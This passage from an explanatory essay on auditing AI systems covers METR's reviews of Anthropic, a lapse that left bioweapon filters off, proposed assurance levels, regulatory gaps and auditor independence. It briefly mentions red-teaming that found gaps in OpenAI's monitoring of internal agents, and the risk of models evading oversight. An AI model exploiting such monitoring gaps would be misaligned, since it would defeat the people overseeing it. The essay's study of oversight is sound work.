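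For a third review, from November, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using internal data and staff interviews. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The researchers could say that there were redactions and whether their conclusions depended on them, so readers can see where evidence is missing but can't judge it.

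In the companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR also reported gaps in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents.

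A review based on a company's own report can't uncover what the company doesn't know. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block conversations about biological weapons had been off for 11 months on platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. This affected 133 million chats (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging of their alerts in May 2025. About 50,000 contractors used the platforms.

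Anthropic had a model re-read all the exchanges. It flagged 1,197, all but 62 of them from staff or deliberate safety tests. Anthropic's reviewers read the 62 from outsiders and found no clearly malicious use. The company still raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible", partly because other unknown gaps of this kind seemed more likely.

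The earlier estimate dates from February 2026, when the filters had been off for nine months. An outsider who had read only that report could not have known this. An auditor checking the alert log would have found no alerts from the contractors' platforms, just as if nothing dangerous had happened there. The way to catch such a fault is to write a harmless test message that should trigger the filter, send it through every route into the system, and see whether an alert appears each time.

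Anthropic has since given METR much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they may publish without prior approval and that Anthropic can redact only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. The November study began before this arrangement and is separate from it, so its heavy redactions don't show how the new terms will work.

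### AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can judge how much to rely on an auditor's conclusion. The levels describe how thoroughly the auditors checked, not how safe the company is.

- At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. The proposal describes this as the best current practice and recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
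- At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. The proposal recommends this as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art.
- At level 3, auditors take still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted.
- At level 4, auditors can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived them in any way that matters.

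Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Level 4 seems especially distant, because auditors would need to know that they had found every copy of every model and that every log was genuine. The methods described under security for proving which model produced a reply cover a small part of that.

The levels would help readers compare reviews in which METR reached the same conclusion, "the risk is low", with very different amounts of access. METR's October review depended on the company's account and would rank low, while the new arrangement seems closer to level 2. But a single number can mislead, because auditors might investigate a company's security in depth and barely look at whether staff can stop its agents, so a level would have to come with a statement of what they covered. Some contributors to the proposal work for organisations that carry out such reviews, including METR.

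### Where the gaps are

The table sets what each regime checks against the four requirements.

| Regime | Verification | Validation | Security | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's Local Law 144 | Selection rates, with no limit to meet | Differences by sex and race only | Nothing | Nothing |
| Digital Services Act | Compliance with legal duties | Whether the platform assessed and reduced risks to society | Risk of people manipulating the service | Some user choices, such as a feed without profiling |
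| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Declared accuracy, usually checked by the provider | Risk management, and monitoring after release | Resistance to attacks | Article 14 |
| SB-53 | Whether the developer follows its own framework | The developer's own assessment of catastrophic risks | Protection of unreleased models from theft | Risk of models evading oversight within the company |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic | Whether the evidence supports claims about risk | Whether surveys and thresholds measure the right thing | Not the main subject | How well the company monitors its own agents |
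| AstraZeneca's audit | Whether staff followed procedures | Whether the procedures were sound | A principle, with no technical test | A principle, with no technical test |

The regimes that cover most of the requirements leave much of the checking to the developer, while New York's has an independent auditor but covers almost nothing except bias. Few of these regimes require a test of the system as people use it, even for the requirements they cover. An auditor in New York could report an impact ratio of 0.95 for a tool that chooses applicants at random. Such a tool would treat groups alike, but it would not help the employer or assess applicants fairly.

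### What a regime for deployed systems would need

An auditor needs claims that could turn out to be false. For the invented housing office, one claim under each heading might be:

| Requirement | Claim | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The model flags at most 4% of honest claims | Score 2,000 honest claims that the office hasn't seen in a test before |
| Validation | It flags honest people with irregular earnings at most twice as often as other honest people | Compare the two rates on claims that investigators have examined |
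| Security | Only two named employees can change the model, and every change leaves a record | Review who has access, and try to make an unrecorded change |
| Control | Officers overturn at least 80% of wrong flags | Put known wrong flags into the queue |

Based on the figures used so far, the office would pass the first check and fail the second and fourth. The model flagged 30% of honest claimants with irregular earnings and 1% of the others, and officers overturned 20 of 50 planted flags.

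The finding should name the audited version by its cryptographic fingerprint. The auditor would compare this daily with the fingerprint of the files on the office's server. Auditors should also test that safeguards work on every route into the system, because in Anthropic's case a setting had switched off the filters for one group of users.

The regime also has to specify when a finding lapses. A yearly audit like New York's can be out of date within a week if the vendor updates the tool. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that every finding list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For the housing office, the assumptions might be that the fingerprint hasn't changed, that claimants still use the same form, and that the model flags between 18 and 54 claims a week. The model usually flags about 36, so ordinary variation would rarely make the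 finding lapse early, but version 13 would flag about 74 and make it lapse at once.

An operator that retrains its model every month can't have a full audit each time. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests combining occasional deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as management, with reviews after major changes and automatic monitoring of the rest. For each new version, the housing office's auditor could repeat the check on honest claims in an afternoon, as long as the office never sees the test claims. The test with planted flags takes ten weeks and could wait for the yearly audit unless the officers' work changed.

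Each new version should be compared with the audited version as well as the one before it. Suppose the audited model wrongly flags 3.0% of honest claims and every update adds 0.2 percentage points. No single update looks important, but the sixth takes the rate to 4.2%, which is over the limit. A provider that applied the AI Act's test of "substantial modification" to each change separately could miss this.

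The finding should also expire, perhaps after 12 months, because some changes, such as new methods of fraud, may not set off any trigger.

New York's experience shows that someone other than the operator should keep a public list of the systems that need an audit, so that people can tell when a report is missing. The reports should also be public, including any claims that failed. Where secrecy is justified, auditors can disclose, as METR did, that a report has redactions and whether their conclusions depend on the redacted material. A regulator could read the full version, and *Frontier AI Auditing* would also give it to the company's board.

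Finally, a failed audit has to lead to a remedy. The Digital Services Act's one-month deadline for a response is a reasonable example to follow, but a plan for improvement doesn't help people the system has already harmed. The housing office should have to switch to a version that passes, or stop using a model, and go back to the people whose claims the faulty version flagged.

### Do audits become a ritual?

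The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can spread without making anyone much safer. Auditors can't inspect everything an organisation does, so they inspect the procedures it uses to control itself. Organisations respond by producing the procedures and records that auditors look for, and a clean report reassures people even though it contains little information about the work itself. When a scandal shows that the audits failed, people usually demand more auditing.

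AstraZeneca's audit fits this description in part, since the auditors checked procedures and tested no system. A housing office would also fit it if its files held a training certificate for every officer but no officer could spot a wrong flag. The requirements listed above could fail in the same way. For example, staff could keep the number of flags between 18 and 54 by adjusting the threshold each week.

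But Power's argument works best against audits that can't produce bad news, and some audits can. The comptroller's staff in New York checked 32 companies themselves instead of reading the department's procedures for checking them, and the department agreed to change how it worked. METR twice published its opinion that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. One way to recognise a ritual audit is to look at how often a regime's auditors find fault and what happens afterwards. If every report is favourable, either the systems are excellent or the audits are too easy, and a second auditor should repeat a sample of the audits to find out which.

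### Who pays, and who is liable?

Auditors may also go easy on the people who pay them. The best evidence comes from outside AI. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and their plants cut pollution.

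The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't prove that payment alone mattered. It also used readings that could be repeated, which isn't always possible with an AI system. But central assignment, fixed fees and rechecking could all be used in audits like the housing office's, where a second auditor can score the same claims.

Under the Digital Services Act, platforms choose and pay their own auditors, with limits. The fee can't depend on the result, the firm can't sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit, and no firm can audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

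METR takes no payment from the companies it reviews. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that donations fund it, although the companies give it access and free use of their models. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves others. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR's access depends on each company's policies. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, but banks can't refuse access to their examiners. During the November study, one of its co-authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. Under METR's updated policy, a co-author in that position would now have to step aside from the project. METR also says that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies.

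Anthropic also had one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, review the misalignment section of the August report. Clubic reports that the model had access to many internal messages, confidential documents and source code, and finished in 24 minutes. The review described the section as honest and broadly accurate, but criticised one passage as more reassuring than the facts supported. Such a review can find mistakes with little effort, but it isn't independent, because Anthropic trained the reviewer and the report was about Anthropic's models, including Claude Mythos 5.

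*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between audit work and the industry in either direction. It also recommends an oversight body, modelled on the one that inspects American accounting firms, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

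Legal liability could make auditors more careful, because people who relied on a negligent report, such as one that certified the housing model without testing it, could sue the auditor. But with too much liability, auditors might refuse difficult work or fill their reports with disclaimers. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a compromise in which auditors who act in good faith get legal protection only if they follow established best practice.

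Companies under audit have an incentive to stay silent about bad results, as New York's employers do when an honest report could become evidence against them. The law could protect employers that publish bad results and promptly fix the fault, but not those that hide them. That would reduce the incentive, but some people who had suffered discrimination might lose the chance to claim compensation, so any protection should cover only penalties owed to the state and leave individuals free to sue.
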